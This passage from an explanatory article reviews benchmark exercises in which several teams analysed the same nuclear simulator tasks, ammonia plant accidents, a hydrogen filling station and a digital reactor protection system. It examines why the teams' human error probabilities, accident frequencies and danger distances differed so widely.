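| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator, complex version | 7 of 14 | High, but many too low |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, complex version | 7 of 10 | Nearly all above 0.1, but many too low |
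| Lower reactor pressure quickly, complex version | 2 of 14 | Some apparently too low |
| Lower reactor pressure quickly, standard version | 1 of 14 | Some apparently too low |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator, standard version | 1 of 14 | Mostly within the range |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, standard version | 0 of 10 | Mostly within the range |
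| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes after they run dry, complex version | 0 of 7 | Many too high |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 | Mostly within a very wide range |

A single indicator made a large difference in the relief valve task. The valve stayed partly open after the crews had tried to close it, and they had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly read "closed" failed, while the seven whose indicator correctly read "open" all succeeded. The false reading hid the leak, and clearer signs of it appeared only after the five minutes were over.

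Failure counts can also make a task look easier than it was. Three crews started bleed and feed in time despite the stuck gauges, but two of them did so because they had unintentionally raised the reactor pressure, which is a separate signal to start. Only the third worked out that the gauges were wrong, and it had extra time because it had been slow with an earlier step.

### What the teams got wrong

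The most serious errors were low estimates for the hardest tasks. For a task that seven of ten crews failed, the organisers' method gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.9 for the true failure probability. A team that predicted 0.2 had recognised the task as difficult, but a PRA using that figure would still understate the task's contribution to risk by a factor of two or more.

The NRC traces this optimism to two habits. Some analysts assumed that a crew had little left to diagnose once it opened the right procedure. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's behaviour as they worked through the steps, and several became so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they didn't question the gauges. Other analysts described the difficulties correctly but did not raise their error probabilities to match. Methods built around detailed stories of how a crew might fail often produced better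 descriptions than methods built around checklists of factors, but not consistently better probability estimates.

The teams also disagreed with one another. Even without the highest and lowest for each task, their predictions spanned a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the tube rupture tasks and about 10 for the feedwater tasks. If the thirteen or so predictions for a task are lognormally distributed, a span of 100 without the two extremes corresponds to an error factor of about 25, and a span of 10 to about 5. At least one of the extreme predictions came from an incorrect assumption about the scenario.

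As a group, the teams put the four hardest tube rupture tasks in the right order. They did not clearly distinguish among the five easier ones, and the crews' results distinguished only some of those. Many individual teams got the order wrong, and some gave all their tasks probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, although the observed results ranged from no failures to failure by every crew.

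For the feedwater accident, the teams correctly expected the complex version to be harder. They also tended to expect that crews who missed the first deadline for bleed and feed would be more likely to miss the second, but all seven crews who missed the first met the second. Many analysts used THERP's dependence formula, which raises the probability of failure after an earlier failure. Under high dependence, the formula gives (1 + N)/2, where N is the probability of failing the second task on its own, so the result is never below 0.5, however easy that task is. At Halden, the situation had improved by the second deadline. The stuck gauges showed flat lines after the steam generators had run dry, which made the fault easier to see, and crews that had got the degraded pump working lost it again, so it no longer distracted them. The crews also had 25 more minutes. None of the teams allowed for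 an early failure making later success more likely.

No method gave consistently high or low probabilities. This matters to regulators, who sometimes use a simple method for screening because they expect it to overestimate the probability of error. If it gives a low probability for a dangerous task, the analyst may drop that task before anyone studies it properly. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, reports that ASEP (Accident Sequence Evaluation Program), a simplified relative of THERP, gave apparently optimistic results in some cases, despite its reputation for conservative estimates.

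The teams predicted the feedwater results after they had seen how the crews handled the tube ruptures, which may be one reason the feedwater predictions were closer together. The NRC team that used ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), one of the story-based methods, had matched the tube rupture results poorly in most cases. It then adjusted its analysis to what it had learned about the Halden crews, and its feedwater predictions were very close to the observed results. The feedwater tasks were also all versions of the same action and may have suited the methods better, which could also explain the narrower spread. Some other teams did worse on the feedwater tasks than on the tube ruptures.

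### The same method in different hands

At Halden, only one method was used by more than one team, so when two teams disagreed, the cause could have been the methods or the people. The organisers of the US follow-up study therefore had at least two teams apply each of four methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes nine teams, one of which used a hybrid method, and four crews at an American plant's training simulator. Unlike the Halden teams, the US teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

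All four crews failed the hardest task, in which they had to stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals were damaged, while an unrelated electrical fault set off many alarms. Three of the four failed to control a tube rupture that directly followed a loss of feedwater. All four started bleed and feed in time, although a false flow reading suggested that water was still reaching the steam generators. The three crews that faced a standard tube rupture all succeeded.

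Most teams put the tasks in roughly the right order, but many again gave too low a probability for the hardest one. The nine predictions for most tasks spanned a factor of about 10 to 30. The standard tube rupture was the exception, although every team rated it the easiest task. Its predictions spanned a factor of about 1,000, mainly because two were far from the rest. Liao and colleagues infer that analysts have no common view of how often a crew fails when conditions are good. Many actions in a PRA are similarly routine, and their probabilities are also the hardest to check.

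Teams that used the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. ASEP, ATHEANA and the approach of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, gave somewhat more consistent results than SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses. This ranking is tentative because only two or three teams used each method. It is also unclear whether sharing a method brought the teams closer together. If nine estimates scatter at random over a factor of 10 to 30, two picked at random will typically differ by a factor of two to four. Teams using the same method could therefore differ by up to a factor of ten even if sharing it had almost no benefit.

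According to Liao and colleagues, a major reason analysts using the same method disagreed was that they made different choices about how to apply it where its guidance was vague or offered several options. One such choice is how to rate the conditions the crew faces. In SPAR-H, an analyst starts from a basic probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis error and multiplies it by a factor for each adverse condition. Suppose one analyst rates a scenario as moderately complex, which doubles the probability to 0.02. Another rates it as highly complex, which multiplies the probability by five, and decides that the same difficulty also puts the crew under high stress, which doubles it again. The second analyst gets 0.1, five times the first analyst's estimate. Because the method's definitions overlap, it is hard to show that either analyst has broken a rule.

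Estimates of time can have an even larger effect. ASEP and part of the EPRI approach use curves that relate the chance of failure to the time available. If half of all crews respond within 10 minutes, and response times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, about 4 per cent of crews respond too late when they have 20 minutes and 0.3 per cent when they have 30. Two analysts who disagree about whether 20 or 30 minutes are available get failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about 14. Analysts can easily disagree by this much because they must decide which steps of the procedure to count and how much time to allow for distractions.

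Teams also disagreed because they treated recovery differently. For the standard tube rupture, two teams using the EPRI approach or a closely related one gave no credit for the chance that the crew would correct its own mistakes, while another team did. Analysts also gathered different information during the plant visit. Some asked trainers whether operators would carry out an action, while others went through the procedure with them and asked what could delay each step. Liao and colleagues found that going through the procedure seemed to give a better understanding of the scenario, and that relying heavily on trainers' opinions sometimes made predictions worse.

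Some of the differences came from mistakes. One team misunderstood the definition of the second-hardest task and gave it too low a probability. A SPAR-H team reported similar probabilities for tasks that its written analysis described as very different, which suggests that nobody had compared the numbers with the text. A second analyst could have caught either error without knowing how the crews would perform.

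A poor analysis can also produce a plausible total. For the bleed and feed task, one ASEP team's probability came mostly from the chance that operators would carry out the actions wrongly, although the false flow reading made it hard to recognise what was happening. A plant that acted on this analysis might have spent money on practising the actions and done nothing about the misleading reading.

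### What so few crews can show

The simulator studies can show that a prediction is far too low for a difficult task, but they can hardly test predictions for easy ones. If crews fail a task once in 100 attempts, the chance that at least one of fourteen crews fails is 13 per cent. If they fail it once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.4 per cent. When none of the fourteen crews failed a task, the organisers gave a range of about 10⁻⁴ to 0.13 for the true probability of failure. Two teams' predictions could therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 and both be consistent with the result.

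An organiser would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻³. Nobody can put that many licensed crews through one scenario. The organisers therefore also ranked the tasks by difficulty, using near misses and problems that crews had overcome as well as failures. The group agreed on this ranking before comparing the predictions with the results, which protects the ranking against hindsight. But the ranking relies partly on judgement and only gives an order, so it can't confirm a probability of 10⁻³.

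Analysts can get larger samples by pooling results from many training sessions, as in the American SACADA and Korean HuREX databases. But Greco, Podofillini and Dang point out that error rates also vary within a single task category, for example because the data come from different plants and scenarios. A pooled rate may therefore be a precise average but still wrong for a particular crew in a particular accident.

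The observed failure rates also can't be used in a PRA without adjustment. The organisers designed some scenarios to be unusually hard, and they often set stricter deadlines than a PRA would. Several crews counted as failing later completed the task and brought the plant under control. The Halden crews also worked without one of their usual members, which added to their workload in the feedwater accident. The comparison with the teams' predictions is still fair as long as the teams knew these conditions, but the same crews might do better at their own plant.

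### IDHEAS

The NRC's commissioners had already asked its staff in 2006 to recommend which HRA models the agency should use. The simulator studies strengthened the case for a new approach, since no existing method was consistently better than the others. The NRC and EPRI set out to combine the stronger features of several methods in the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly to reduce the variation between analysts.

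A second reason, according to Xing and colleagues, is that many older methods had little data behind them, and the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The NRC's staff therefore searched the literature for error rates measured in nuclear plants, simulators and other fields, and sorted them into 27 tables. These cover twenty factors that influence performance, along with subjects such as recovery and the time people need to finish a task.

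IDHEAS is now a family of methods. The version for everyday use at the NRC is IDHEAS-ECA, where ECA stands for event and condition assessment. In its report on the method, NRC divides a human action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst works out which of these could fail and which conditions apply, and a software package calculates the probability. It combines the chance that the crew runs out of time, Pₜ, with the chance that it makes a mistake even with enough time, P꜀:

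P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − P꜀)

If Pₜ is 0.02 and P꜀ is 0.03, for example, the result is about 0.05.

Three factors set the basic error probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other seventeen, such as noise, fatigue and poor procedures, increase it. IDHEAS-ECA adds their effects, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Two factors that would each triple the error rate raise it fivefold when their effects are added and ninefold when they are multiplied. Adding therefore limits the overestimate when an analyst counts one difficulty under two factors.

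The fixed tables and the software should prevent some of the disagreements seen at Ispra, where teams took different numbers from the same handbook. But analysts still have to judge which tasks are critical, how long each will take, and whether a scenario counts as unfamiliar or complex. Teams in the US study differed on these kinds of choices.

NRC has since paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the way IDHEAS-ECA combines the factors. The laboratory reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of HRA methods. This work can show whether the formula is reasonable, but not whether two analysts would give it the same inputs. There appears to be no published exercise since 2020 in which several teams independently applied IDHEAS-ECA to the same tasks to see whether they agree more closely than users of the older methods.

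## Seven teams and one ammonia store: the chemical industry exercises

A reactor analyst can stop at core damage, but an analyst of a chemical plant usually has to estimate whom an accident would kill and where. This means estimating how often each kind of release would occur, then how much would escape, how far the cloud would spread and what dose would be fatal, and teams can disagree at every step.

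Analysts usually report the results as individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident kills someone who stays at a given spot day and night. Analysts map it by joining points of equal risk into a contour around the plant. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

### The first ammonia exercise

The JRC coordinated its first exercise of this kind, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazard Analysis, from 1988 to 1990. The JRC says one aim was to contribute to common approaches to risk analysis. According to CORDIS, the reference plant had a sea terminal for refrigerated ammonia, a 15,000-tonne tank, a pipeline and a pressurised store.

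Eleven teams with very different backgrounds took part. In the Belgian team, the nuclear safety department of the inspection company Vinçotte planned to apply its reactor methods and computer codes, and the chemical company Solvay contributed its knowledge of chemical processes and gas dispersion.

Technica, a London consultancy, planned to analyse the plant twice with its own software package, SAFETI, first quickly with the default settings and then in detail with more data prepared by hand. Any difference between these two results would come from the method. The Dutch environment ministry would independently do the fast analysis with the same software, so that any difference from Technica's fast result would come from the people doing the work. Few exercises can separate these two effects, though the US simulator study tried to.

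Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not analyse in enough detail why they differed. The European Commission therefore funded a second exercise, ASSURANCE, whose stated objectives included explaining the discrepancies.

### The ASSURANCE plant and its eleven accidents

The seven teams came from six countries and included a consultancy, a university, national research institutes and the British safety regulator. The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the teams' work. Lauridsen and colleagues identify the teams only by number.

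The plant stored up to 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in one tank at −33°C, cold enough for it to stay liquid without pressure, and up to 100 tonnes in each of ten smaller pressurised tanks. Ships, trucks and a pipeline delivered the ammonia. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings and weather to hide its identity. They also made the population denser than it really was, because estimates diverge most at the low doses far from a plant, and they didn't want this to inflate the spread.

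Each team first searched for hazards with its own methods. The lists differed a lot in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The organisers then asked every team to analyse the same eleven accidents, taken from team 6's list.

This choice caused trouble later. Team 6 counted how many independent failures had to occur before an accident could happen, and rated an accident as less likely the more failures it required, instead of estimating frequencies. This method requires knowing where a pipe breaks but not how many metres of pipe could break. The other six teams needed the length, which the accident descriptions did not give.

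### The ten-inch pipe

One of the common accidents was the rupture of a ten-inch pipe connected to the refrigerated tank. The highest estimate was 4×10⁻⁴ per year and the lowest 2×10⁻⁸, a ratio of 20,000. Most teams started from a rupture rate per metre of pipe per year, multiplied it by the length of the pipe, and multiplied the result by the share of the year in which the pipe was in use. Team 4 assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours:

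10⁻⁷ × 100 × 20/8,760 ≈ 2×10⁻⁸ per year

Team 5 assumed 800 metres in constant use:

8.8×10⁻⁸ × 800 × 1 ≈ 7×10⁻⁵ per year

The two results differ by a factor of about 3,000. The teams assumed different hours of use, which account for a factor of 438, and different pipe lengths, which account for a factor of 8. They largely agreed on how often a metre of pipe ruptures, with rates that differ by just 12 per cent.

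The organisers then told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. Team 4 now got 9×10⁻⁷ and team 5 got 8×10⁻⁷. The five teams that gave a figure agreed to within a factor of six.

Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such misunderstandings partly to the exercise itself, since plant staff would be more involved in a normal study and could easily say how long a pipe is in use. That is fair, but a consultant who works mostly from drawings could make the same mistake in a real study, with no other teams' results to reveal it.

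Team 3's result is harder to explain. It had assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours from the start, so the new instructions should have changed little. Yet its estimate fell by a factor of nearly 90, from 4×10⁻⁴ to 4.6×10⁻⁶. The team must have changed something other than the length and the hours. Damage from external impacts had contributed most of the total in its first calculation. The teams had discussed their first results at a workshop before they recalculated, so some of the improvement may have come from teams moving towards each other rather than from better information about the plant.

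### When common assumptions did not help

The organisers fixed similar facts, such as the number of ship and truck deliveries per year, for most of the other accidents. The table shows the ratio of the highest frequency estimate to the lowest before and after this step, calculated from Lauridsen and colleagues' figures.

| Accident | First calculation | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
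| Rupture of a four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a twenty-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 100 | 15 |
| Major leak from the eight-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank (nothing fixed) | 250 | 250 |
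| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of another four-inch pipe | 12 | 19 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,133 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the spread fell to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck unloading arm. In their own figures, however, the ratio was still 615 for the ship unloading arm and grew to 3,133 for the truck's tank.

An unloading arm is the jointed pipe that connects a ship or truck to the plant. Once all the teams assumed eight ship deliveries a year, they could disagree only about the chance of a failure per delivery, and their figures for this ranged from 1.6×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Even the modest improvement in the table may not be real. Team 5 first reported 4.1×10⁻⁶ per year, but its stated assumptions of six deliveries a year and 6.8×10⁻⁶ per delivery give 4.1×10⁻⁵, so someone probably got the power of ten wrong. With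 the corrected figure, the original ratio would have been about 580, and fixing the number of deliveries would not have reduced it.

The increase for the truck's tank also comes from a single number. Team 5 first gave 7.4×10⁻⁹ per year, which matches its failure rate of 6.5×10⁻⁶ per year if a truck is on site for ten hours a year. Under the common assumption of 15 hours, the estimate should have risen to about 1.1×10⁻⁸. The published figure is 4.7×10⁻⁶, which would require a truck to be on site for most of the year. Lauridsen and colleagues don't comment on this, and it may well be an error. Without that figure, the ratio would be 80.

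Team 3 was the outlier on the truck unloading arm, with an estimate of 2.1×10⁻³ per year against the next highest of 6×10⁻⁶. It included four causes: a mechanical break in the arm, a truck moving while still connected, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It found data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which accounted for most of its estimate.

Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would be much smaller without it. But the estimate is not necessarily wrong, because the teams that relied on a general failure rate for unloading arms may have left out drivers who pull away too early and workers who connect the arm badly. At ten deliveries a year, team 3's figure means one failure in about 5,000 deliveries, while the lowest estimate means one in 67 million. Companies make enough deliveries of this kind that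 it should be possible to rule out at least one of these figures from accident records, though this would be much harder for most of the other accidents.

### Rival meanings of "catastrophic rupture"

The refrigerated tank had a steel inner tank and a concrete outer wall that could hold the contents if the steel failed. All the teams had to analyse its "catastrophic rupture", which they interpreted in at least three ways. Some assumed that the entire contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete held the liquid, so ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof failed.

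The definition affects both the frequency and the consequences. Team 3 estimated that the steel tank would fail once in a million years and that the ammonia would get past the concrete in 4 per cent of those cases. Its frequency was therefore 10⁻⁶ per year for a contained rupture and 4×10⁻⁸ for an uncontained one. An analyst thinking of the milder accident will report a higher frequency and a shorter danger distance than one thinking of the worse accident, and both can be right.

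Teams also classified the tank's design differently. Teams 1 and 2 took their failure rates from the same source, but team 1 treated the installation as a tank with a protective outer shell and used 5×10⁻⁷ per year, while team 2 treated it as a "full containment" tank and used 10⁻⁸. An engineer could resolve this 50-fold difference by inspecting the tank to see which description fitted its concrete wall.

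Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the largest contributor to uncertainty in the calculated risk, above the failure data and the gas dispersion models.

### How far the cloud would reach

To compare consequences, the organisers asked how far from the plant the ammonia concentration would reach 6,200 parts per million (ppm), a level at which half an hour's exposure would kill about one person in a hundred. For the refrigerated tank, the answers ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres in calm weather, when gas disperses slowly.

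The distances varied most for a ship's tank that spills ammonia onto water, from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Part of the ammonia dissolves and part evaporates. The teams drew on the literature and experiments for the share that evaporates, and their figures ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. They disagreed here because experts had not yet settled how such a spill behaves.

After the recalculation, the teams' frequency estimates were closest for the ten-inch pipe, but their danger distances for the same accident still ranged from 80 to 3,466 metres. Their estimates of how fast the ammonia would flow out differed by only a factor of three, so most of this spread must have arisen later in the calculation. One reason was that analysts had to choose a type of dispersion model by judging whether the cloud would be lighter or heavier than air. Ammonia gas is lighter, but a cold cloud full of droplets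 can be heavier and stay near the ground.

### Drawing a line on the map

Planners use these results to decide where people may build houses. In the Netherlands at the time, the limit for individual risk was 10⁻⁵ per year around existing plants and 10⁻⁶ around new ones. Lauridsen and colleagues converted each team's contours into circles of equal area. Five teams had comparable results.

| Team | Radius of the 10⁻⁵ contour (m) | Radius of the 10⁻⁶ contour (m) |
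|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 925 |
| 5 | 530 | 1,150 |
| 4 | 545 | 820 |
| 1 | 565 | 1,325 |
| 3 | 1,310 | 1,676 |

The largest 10⁻⁵ radius is about ten times the smallest, so the area inside it is 110 times as large. A planner would have restricted building on about 0.05 square kilometres using team 2's result and on more than 5 square kilometres using team 3's. The other three teams were within 7 per cent of each other, although their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by factors of ten or more.

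The radii differ less than the frequencies because risk falls quickly with distance. If team 1 had underestimated every frequency by a factor of ten, its true 10⁻⁵ contour would lie where it drew the 10⁻⁶ contour, at 1,325 metres instead of 565, which is only 2.3 times as far. For the 10⁻⁶ contour, the largest radius was only twice the smallest.

French planners avoided frequencies and based their zones on the consequences of selected accidents, but the teams' estimates of those consequences also differed widely. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the inner zone would have extended 570 metres according to team 5 and 3,800 metres according to team 3.

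The teams' conclusions about societal risk were clearer, although their estimates varied widely. Their estimates of how many people would die in an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so all six teams that did the calculation found the risk unacceptable. But the organisers had deliberately placed too many people near the plant, which made this an easy case. If the real risk had been close to the limit, a hundredfold spread would have put some teams above it and others below.

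### Agreement on what is most likely

The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. In the first calculation, four of them considered a failure of the ship unloading arm the most likely of the eleven accidents. After the recalculation, all six did, though their estimates of its frequency ranged from 1.3×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻³ per year. Based on frequency alone, every team would then have advised a plant manager who could fund only one improvement to address the unloading arm.

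Lauridsen and colleagues also report that all the teams agreed the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely event. This slightly overstates the agreement, because team 4 estimated a lower frequency for the ten-inch pipe and team 3 for an uncontained rupture of the refrigerated tank. Still, every team ranked the truck's tank at or near the bottom in the first calculation.

Some of this agreement came from shared data. Teams 1 and 2 reported identical frequencies for the ship unloading arm and for the ship's tank because they used the same failure rates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

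Team 6, which counted barriers, reached almost the opposite ranking. It placed accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Counting barriers gives a barrier that almost never fails the same weight as one that fails often, so a well-built steel tank counts as only one barrier even though it may be more reliable than four weak ones.

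### Operational uncertainty

The ASSURANCE organisers first tried to sort the differences into the standard types of uncertainty (parameter, model and completeness). They found that they could measure only parameter uncertainty, because the teams' models included different events and could not all run on the same inputs. They also found that the standard types didn't describe the differences very well. The disagreement between teams 4 and 5 about the ten-inch pipe, for example, was not caused by a lack of scientific knowledge about pipes.

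Lauridsen and colleagues therefore added the category of operational uncertainty, for differences that the analysts themselves introduce. Their examples include analysts' choice of database and of numbers within it, how they divide up the system, and which physical model they choose and how. National rules, the analysts' experience, and the time and money available are also on the list. Lauridsen and colleagues contrast operational uncertainty with cases in which the knowledge does not exist, as with ammonia spilled on water.

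The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Experiments can reduce uncertainty about the spill, while clearer definitions and better plant information can reduce uncertainty about the pipe. But many cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. Team 3, for example, had no data on how often drivers pull away too early, so it had to guess, though including a guess at all was its choice. Calling uncertainty operational does not settle whether it amounts to error.

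Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts state their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to check them, and that they define catastrophic accidents very precisely. They concede that a complete list of assumptions is hard to produce.

### Inspectors reviewing one analysis

In practice, authorities usually receive a single risk analysis from the plant's operator and have to judge it. The JRC tested this situation in BEQUAR, an exercise for countries that had recently joined the European Union or were about to. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European Countries* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how ten reviewers acted as inspectors and examined the same risk analysis of a Hungarian food-processing plant that stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol.

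The reviewers could add or remove accidents and change the frequencies and the assumptions about how a given dose affects people, but they could not change the calculations of how the gas spreads. Everyone started from the same document and calculated the risk with the same software, ARIPAR. The risk estimates still differed considerably, and Fabbri and colleagues judge that the reviewers' opinions varied at least as much as those of the teams in the earlier exercises.

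For the sulphur dioxide, the reviewers mostly calculated higher risks than the operator had. The choice of formula for converting a dose into a chance of death usually affected the results more than the frequencies did. The time workers would need to stop a leak received little attention, although later calculations showed that the risk rose substantially if they took longer than the 20 minutes the operator had assumed.

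BEQUAR may overstate how much experienced inspectors would disagree, because several countries were new to the European rules and some reviewers without access to failure databases relied on their own impressions. But authorities elsewhere can lack the same resources. The results also suggest that common software, which the Netherlands later prescribed, removes only the disagreements that come from the software itself.

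### A hydrogen filling station

Analysts have less experience with newer technologies. In HyQRA, nine organisations from seven countries assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station surrounded by flats, shops and a school. Ham, Marangon and colleagues report in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station* that the organisers let participants use their usual methods, and that the results differed so much in kind that they could hardly be compared. Only two organisations calculated individual and societal risk.

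Two others used a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood and severity of each accident and colours the result green or red. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 accidents in the red area. The Norwegian company GexCon placed every accident in the green area, which would mean that the station needed no further safety measures. Part of the contradiction arose because the two had set different boundaries between the categories on their grids.

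The participants also disagreed about whether escaping hydrogen would catch fire. Some assumed that it always would, while others put the chance of no ignition as high as 85 per cent. Pisa and GexCon cited the same source for ignition, though GexCon also used a second model. Pisa assumed that the hydrogen would always ignite, while GexCon put the chance that it would not at 76 per cent.

The organisers then added a second stage with four leaks, each defined down to the size of the hole and the direction of the jet. One was an 8-millimetre hole in a vessel inside the compressor container. The participants' estimates of how fast the hydrogen would escape were all between 0.83 and 1.37 kilograms per second, but their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar above atmospheric pressure, a factor of 60. Ham and colleagues think the participants made different assumptions about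 the container. The pressure inside keeps rising until the walls give way, and the organisers had apparently not specified how strong the walls were.

### Ammonia clouds that someone measured

In all these exercises, the organisers could compare the teams only with each other. But researchers can test one part of the calculation, gas dispersion, directly by releasing ammonia in an open field and measuring the cloud. Between 2021 and 2024, groups from Europe and North America compared their models with two such sets of trials. According to *Jack Rabbit III*, a page by ADMLC, a British committee on dispersion modelling, 21 groups submitted 27 sets of results.

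The Desert Tortoise trials in Nevada in 1983 released up to 41 tonnes of ammonia at a time. The FLADIS trials in Sweden in 1993 and 1994 were much smaller. *Summary of Results from the Jack Rabbit III International Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers gave every group the same description of each release, including the size of the opening, the flow rate and the weather. The predictions still spanned roughly one to two orders of magnitude around the measurements. In the first Desert Tortoise trial, for example, instruments 100 metres away measured 49,490 ppm, and the predictions ranged from about 11,000 to 264,000 ppm.

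Most models came reasonably close when the groups gave them suitable inputs, and the most detailed simulations mostly agreed to within a factor of two. This suggests that the physics of a cloud over flat ground is fairly well understood. The release was given in this exercise, but the ASSURANCE teams had to work it out themselves, which left more room for disagreement.

Groups that used the same software could still get different answers. Two groups ran a program called HPAC, one with the full description of the releases and the other with only the limited information it would normally have when advising on a real emergency, plus cautious assumptions about the rest. For one Swedish trial, the first group predicted 6,622 ppm at a point 20 metres from the source, and the second predicted 458 ppm. The measured value was 14,190 ppm, so the assumptions meant to be cautious had produced the lower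 and less accurate figure.

Five groups used PHAST, a program widely used to model industrial accidents. The conference slides by Gant and colleagues list four of these groups' predictions for the same point. Three groups predicted between 4,256 and 4,268 ppm, less than a third of the measured concentration. The fourth predicted 11,592 ppm, which was the closest to the measurement. The differences came mainly from whether a group described the source as pure vapour or as a mixture of vapour and liquid.

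## Six models of one digital reactor protection system

The participants in DIGMAP, an exercise on digital safety systems that ran from 2017 to 2021, shared far more than the groups in the ammonia dispersion exercise had. They used the same plant, failure data and model of the pumps and valves and, after a first comparison, the same rules for grouping components. Their highest final estimate of core damage frequency was only 24 per cent above the lowest.

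Nuclear plants are replacing analogue controls with digital ones, partly because analogue parts are becoming obsolete. Redundant channels often run identical copies of a program, so a single programming fault could disable all of them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024; "I&C" means instrumentation and control) presents the DIGMAP benchmark as a step towards internationally agreed methods for modelling such systems. Six organisations each built their own model of the same system: the French utility EDF, the Korean research institute KAERI, the Dutch consultancy NRG, the Czech institute ÚJV, the Finnish research centre VTT, and Germany's GRS, which had also joined the Ispra exercise on event sequences. Britain's nuclear regulator helped interpret the results.

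### An invented plant with invented data

The reference plant is a simplified boiling water reactor that loses its main water supply 0.05 times a year. The protection system must then shut the reactor down and start the emergency systems. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two subsystems, A and B. In each subsystem, one unit compares the measurements with a limit, and a second unit sends the safety signal if at least two of the four divisions call for it.

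Subsystem A can shut the reactor down when the containment pressure is too high, and subsystem B when the water level is too low. Either signal is enough, so the two halves of the protection system back each other up, but they use the same electronics and much of the same software.

The participants made up the failure data. They assumed that most electronic modules fail two to five times per million hours. They also assumed that the operating software in a module fails once in 100,000 demands, and that the application software, which carries out the safety logic, fails once in 10,000. Automatic tests and a manual test every six months find hardware faults, but no test finds software faults.

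The participants chose these figures partly with the results in mind. According to Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*, they settled on illustrative software figures after discussing how much weight software failures should have. They also revised the mechanical data after seeing preliminary results, to keep mechanical and digital failures in balance. Real plants have several pumps for each job and the reference plant had one, so the participants divided the usual mechanical failure figures by 100. All six teams then used the same mechanical model, which contributed 5.08×10⁻⁵ per year to each team's core damage frequency.

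### The first comparison

The teams' first results showed what Porthin and colleagues call "extreme variability". They varied because the teams made different choices about which components could fail together from a common cause. The same choice could change the result for the four pumps by a factor of more than 800.

Analysts can make this choice for the protection system in many ways. One analyst may put all the processor modules in a single group because they are the same product. Another may separate the processors that check measurements from those that count votes, since they do different jobs. A third may group only the processors that handle the same signal. The decision about whether one cause could disable both subsystems had some of the largest effects, and Porthin and colleagues thought both answers had merit.

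They give no figures for this first round. Because the variability could have hidden every other difference between the models, the participants agreed on a shared and deliberately cautious definition, in which most identical modules in the two subsystems belong to one group. They assumed fully independent subsystems only in a separate calculation.

The participants then compared the models in detail. Each team supplied its 100 most important minimal cut sets for core damage and for the failure of three safety signals. The participants sorted these by the type of module that had failed, took VTT's probabilities as the reference, and looked for an explanation wherever another team's figure differed by a factor of two or more.

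In this search, the teams found several mistakes, including confusion between failures per hour and failures per demand. Suppose an analyst reads a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand as a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, for a component that staff test every six months. A fault would go unnoticed for about 2,190 hours on average, so the analyst would calculate that the component is out of action about 2 per cent of the time, about 2,000 times the intended figure. The teams also corrected errors in test settings and in the calculation of failures that affect many modules at once.

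### Close totals with different contents

The table shows the final results and those from the separate calculation with independent subsystems. A basic event is a single failure at the bottom of a fault tree, so the number of basic events indicates how detailed each model was.

| Team | Basic events | Core damage frequency (per year) | Shutdown signal fails | Shutdown signal fails, independent subsystems |
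|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | 64 | 6.33×10⁻⁵ | 2.50×10⁻⁴ | 2.76×10⁻⁷ |
| VTT | 72 | 6.32×10⁻⁵ | 2.37×10⁻⁴ | 2.53×10⁻⁷ |
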